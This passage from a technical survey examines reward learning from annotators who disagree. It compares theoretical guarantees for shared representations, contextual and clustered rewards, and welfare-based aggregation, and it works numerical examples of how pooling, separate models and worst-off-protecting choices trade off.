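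Disagreement therefore helps us estimate U, although it biases a pooled fit. The condition is least likely to hold for small minorities with unusual tastes, whom personalization is often meant to serve.

### Guarantees for each annotator

Park and colleagues fit U and all personal weights together by maximum likelihood (they also allow nonlinear representations), build a confidence set, and compute a pessimistic policy for each annotator. Their Theorem 3.1 holds for all N annotators at once. For linear representations, the loss of annotator i is at most of order

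C_i √( k²(d + N)/(γ⁴Nm) + (k + log(N/δ))/(γ²m) ),

up to logarithmic factors and a regularization term. C_i measures how well the data cover that annotator's best policy. The first term comes from learning the representation and the second from learning the personal weights. The factor γ⁴ makes the bound very sensitive to large reward gaps. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the first term grows by a factor of 91 after taking the square root, compared with 9.5 from the 1/γ in Lemma 3.1. (Park and colleagues write that their constant κ equals γ for the logistic function, but by their own definition it is 1/γ.)

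A second theorem covers a new annotator, who labels m pairs after the representation has been fixed. This leaves only k personal weights to fit, and the bound has the same form, with log(1/δ) instead of log(N/δ). The bound requires the new annotator's reward to lie in the space spanned by the earlier annotators' rewards. Someone who cares about a feature that none of the earlier annotators cared about will get a biased reward estimate, however many pairs they label.

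For a party m with n comparisons of its own, Zhong and colleagues bound the data-norm error by a constant times

√( (r² + dr² log(d)/M + log(M/δ))/n ),

where M is the number of parties and r is the shared dimension, called k above. A party can be one person or a group. With d = 4,096, r = 10, M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the terms in the numerator add up to about 3,500. Fitting each party separately gives d + log(M/δ), or about 4,100, so the guaranteed gain is small. It becomes large only with many more parties, and with an unlimited number the numerator would fall to little more than 100.

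Neither theorem covers the case where sharing would be most useful, when each person provides few labels relative to the number of features. Zhong and colleagues require n to be much larger than d for every party, and Park and colleagues require n to be at least of order d for linear representations. Fifty labels per person with 4,096 features would meet neither condition.

These upper bounds can also rank methods incorrectly. Zhong and colleagues ran a simulation with 24 features, 24 parties and a shared dimension of 3. With all constants set to 1 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 44 for the shared fit and 30 for separate fits, so the bounds would favor separate fits. But in the simulation, the shared fit produced the better policy at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party.

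### Using what is known about each annotator

A developer may know an annotator's age, education or native language without having many of that person's labels. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, put such facts into a context vector c of dimension d_c and use the reward

r(c, s, a) = cᵀΘφ(s,a).

The matrix Θ has d_c × d entries, but under the assumption that its rank is at most k, it has only about (d_c + d)k free parameters. If c identifies the annotator, with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, the model becomes the shared representation above, and the count for 1,000 annotators is again 50,960.

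The algorithm first fits Θ under the rank limit. This problem is not convex, so the algorithm writes Θ as a product of two thin matrices and runs gradient descent on both factors. A singular value decomposition of the result gives the important directions for contexts and for responses. The algorithm then projects the data onto these directions and computes a pessimistic policy in the smaller space, with a wider confidence set to allow for errors in the directions.

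With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality is of order

√( ((d_c + d)k + log(1/δ))/n ),

where n now counts the labels of all annotators together. With 100 context features, k = 5 and 100,000 labels, this comes to 0.46, compared with 2.0 for an unrestricted Θ. The saving depends on having many context features. The rank of Θ can't exceed d_c, so with five context features and k = 5 the restriction saves nothing.

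Contexts can also be used to correct for unrepresentative annotators. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on labels from college students and then used by preschool children. A pooled reward would suit the students, but a contextual reward can be evaluated at the children's contexts if the labels cover differences in age. Two people with the same context still get the same reward, however much they disagree.

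Lee and colleagues report that their method had smaller suboptimality than greedy policies or the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, both on synthetic data and on PersonalLLM, a benchmark that represents different users by different reward models. The advantage was largest when the rank was low and the dimension high. Their method also stayed stable when they added uninformative features, while the alternatives got worse. Because the preferences in PersonalLLM come from models, these experiments do not test whether a few facts about real people predict what they prefer.

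### Grouping annotators into clusters

Training a separate language model for each annotator may be impractical, so Park and colleagues also study grouping annotators into K clusters, each with its own reward and policy. Their method assigns each annotator to the cluster whose reward makes that person's choices most probable, and chooses the K rewards to maximize the total likelihood under these assignments.

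Theorem 3.4 bounds the sum of all annotators' losses. The bound has a variance term that grows with K and a bias term that measures how far annotators differ from their cluster, so a larger K trades bias for variance. The variance part of the average loss is of order

( kK log(m/k)/m )^{1/4}.

With k = 10 and K = 5, this is 1.13 at 50 labels per annotator and 0.50 at 5,000, ignoring constants. Halving it takes about 16 times as many labels, rather than the usual four times, because the proof has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. Pessimism would need a confidence set for each of these assignments, so the method doesn't use it, and the theorem instead assumes that the data cover every policy well.

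Park and colleagues tested the individual and clustered rewards on summaries of Reddit posts, using the five workers who had labeled the most pairs. Each worker contributed 5,373 training comparisons, and the clustered version used two clusters. With LLaMA 3 8B, both kinds of personalized reward predicted held-out choices significantly better than one pooled reward (p < 0.006) when the top 30% of the network's layers were also trained. Personalized rewards did less well when the whole network was frozen, which is the case linear theory describes. Pooling therefore lost predictive accuracy even among five workers on one task. The experiment provides little evidence about annotators with 50 labels each, since these five had about a hundred times as many.

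### One policy for people who disagree

Often a developer can release only one policy, so the annotators' rewards have to be combined. Fitting one reward to the pooled comparisons combines them implicitly. Zhong and colleagues give an example with two equal groups. One assigns rewards of 1, ½ and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other assigns 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled choice probability is 50%, so a pooled reward can't single out B as the compromise. The average reward can't either, since it is ½ for all three.

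Zhong and colleagues compare three welfare functions. Utilitarian welfare is the average of the parties' values, egalitarian welfare is the lowest of them, and Nash welfare is their geometric mean. The last two select B. For each welfare function, the algorithm fits the party rewards with a shared representation and then picks the policy with the highest welfare under the least favorable rewards in the confidence sets. The loss in welfare is at most C* times the data-norm bound above, where C* is the coverage of the best policy's features for the worst-covered party. The rate is the same in all three cases, although C* can differ because each welfare function has its own best policy. They also prove a lower bound of order C*√(r/n), which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about √r even with very many parties.

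Some welfare functions need information that comparisons don't provide. Suppose that response X gives two parties rewards of 1 and 0, and response Y gives both 0.45. Egalitarian welfare, which ranks responses by their lowest reward, favors Y. Adding 1 to the second party's reward for both responses changes none of that party's choices, but the lowest reward is now 1 for X and 0.45 for Y, so egalitarian welfare favors X. Such shifts don't change which response has the higher average reward, because they raise both averages equally.

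Zhong and colleagues fix the level by adding the same constant C₀ to every reward, which also keeps all values positive. They acknowledge that the choice of C₀ can affect the result. In this example, Nash welfare favors Y at C₀ = 1.5 and X at C₀ = 3. Normally, multiplying one party's rewards by a constant doesn't change which option Nash welfare favors. This would help when annotators differ in consistency, which makes their fitted rewards too large or too small by a constant factor. Adding C₀ removes this advantage because the factor no longer multiplies the whole reward.

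Zhong and colleagues prove that their Nash policy is also approximately efficient, meaning that no alternative can raise one party's value by a fraction τ without harming another. The bound on τ is M times the bound on the loss. In their simulation with 24 parties, it is about 2.9 at the largest sample size, taking constants and coverage as 1, so the guarantee would allow a policy under which one party's value could almost quadruple without harming the others. The simulated results were much better than this bound. The Nash policy had a lower welfare loss than two pooled fits, one of which gave every party equal total weight, so unequal numbers of labels were not the main reason pooling failed.

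### Averaging rewards or averaging choices

Park and colleagues combine rewards with the rule

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(αr_i) ),

which becomes the average as α goes to 0, the lowest reward as α goes to −∞, and the highest as α goes to +∞. They prove upper and lower bounds for the resulting policy that resemble their bounds for individual annotators, with a constant that depends on α.

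They also propose asking annotators for probabilities instead of a single choice, which a developer can then combine before fitting a reward. For two responses, the ordinary average of the probabilities gives the same limit as pooled binary labels. The geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, averages the log-odds. In the 80–20 example, it gives the first response a probability of 55%, which corresponds to the correct average gap of +0.2, while the ordinary average gives 49%. This method recovers the average reward only if people report probabilities that match their Bradley–Terry choice probabilities, which is a demanding assumption.

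Annotators may also misreport their preferences to influence the outcome. Suppose one annotator gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, all the others give 20% and 80%, and the rule takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 33% and 67%. By reporting about 87% and 13%, the dissenter can move the result to their own 60% and 40%. Park and colleagues remove this incentive by charging each annotator for the harm their report does to the others, as in some auctions. Zhong and colleagues cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025), who showed that several methods for combining preferences can be manipulated, including the pessimistic welfare rule.

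Some collective preferences fit no reward function. If three equal groups rank the responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and always choose according to their rankings, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues estimate the choice probabilities directly and look for a von Neumann winner, a random mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. In this example, the mixture picks each response a third of the time. Their guarantee covers a finite list of prompts and responses without features, and it is loose. For one prompt, three responses and two parties, it is informative only above about 30,000 comparisons per party, while in their simulation the loss was already approaching zero by 4,000.

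### Average, worst-off and new annotators

The theorems bound different quantities, so their rates are not directly comparable.

| Result | What it bounds |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, dual active learning | Loss under one reward that all annotators share |
| Park and colleagues, personal rewards | Loss of every annotator, including the worst-off |
| Park and colleagues, frozen representation | Loss of a new annotator who supplies labels |
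| Park and colleagues, clusters | Total loss over all annotators |
| Lee and colleagues, contextual rewards | Loss over the contexts in which the policy is used |
| Zhong and colleagues, welfare functions | Loss in the chosen measure of welfare |

The average error across annotators can be small even when the error for one of them is large. If the root-mean-square error over 1,000 annotators is 0.2, the error for a single annotator could be as high as 6.3.

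The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of methods. Suppose that 98% of people prefer the first of two responses by 0.5, that 2% prefer the second by 3, and that each person labels the pair five times. A pooled reward, fitted to many people, selects the first response for everyone. A separate model for each person selects whichever response that person chose more often. A third method gives everyone the response that minimizes the largest individual loss.

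| Method | Average loss | Largest expected loss for any person |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Separate models | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| One response for all, chosen to protect the worst-off | 0.49 | 0.5 |

Pooling has the lowest average loss because separate models trained on five noisy labels are wrong for 28% of the majority. Separate models are by far the best for the minority. If the product allows only one response, choosing it to protect the worst-off gives an average loss eight times that of pooling. Separate models can't be used for a new person who has labeled nothing, and the pooled reward's expected loss for that person is still 0.06.
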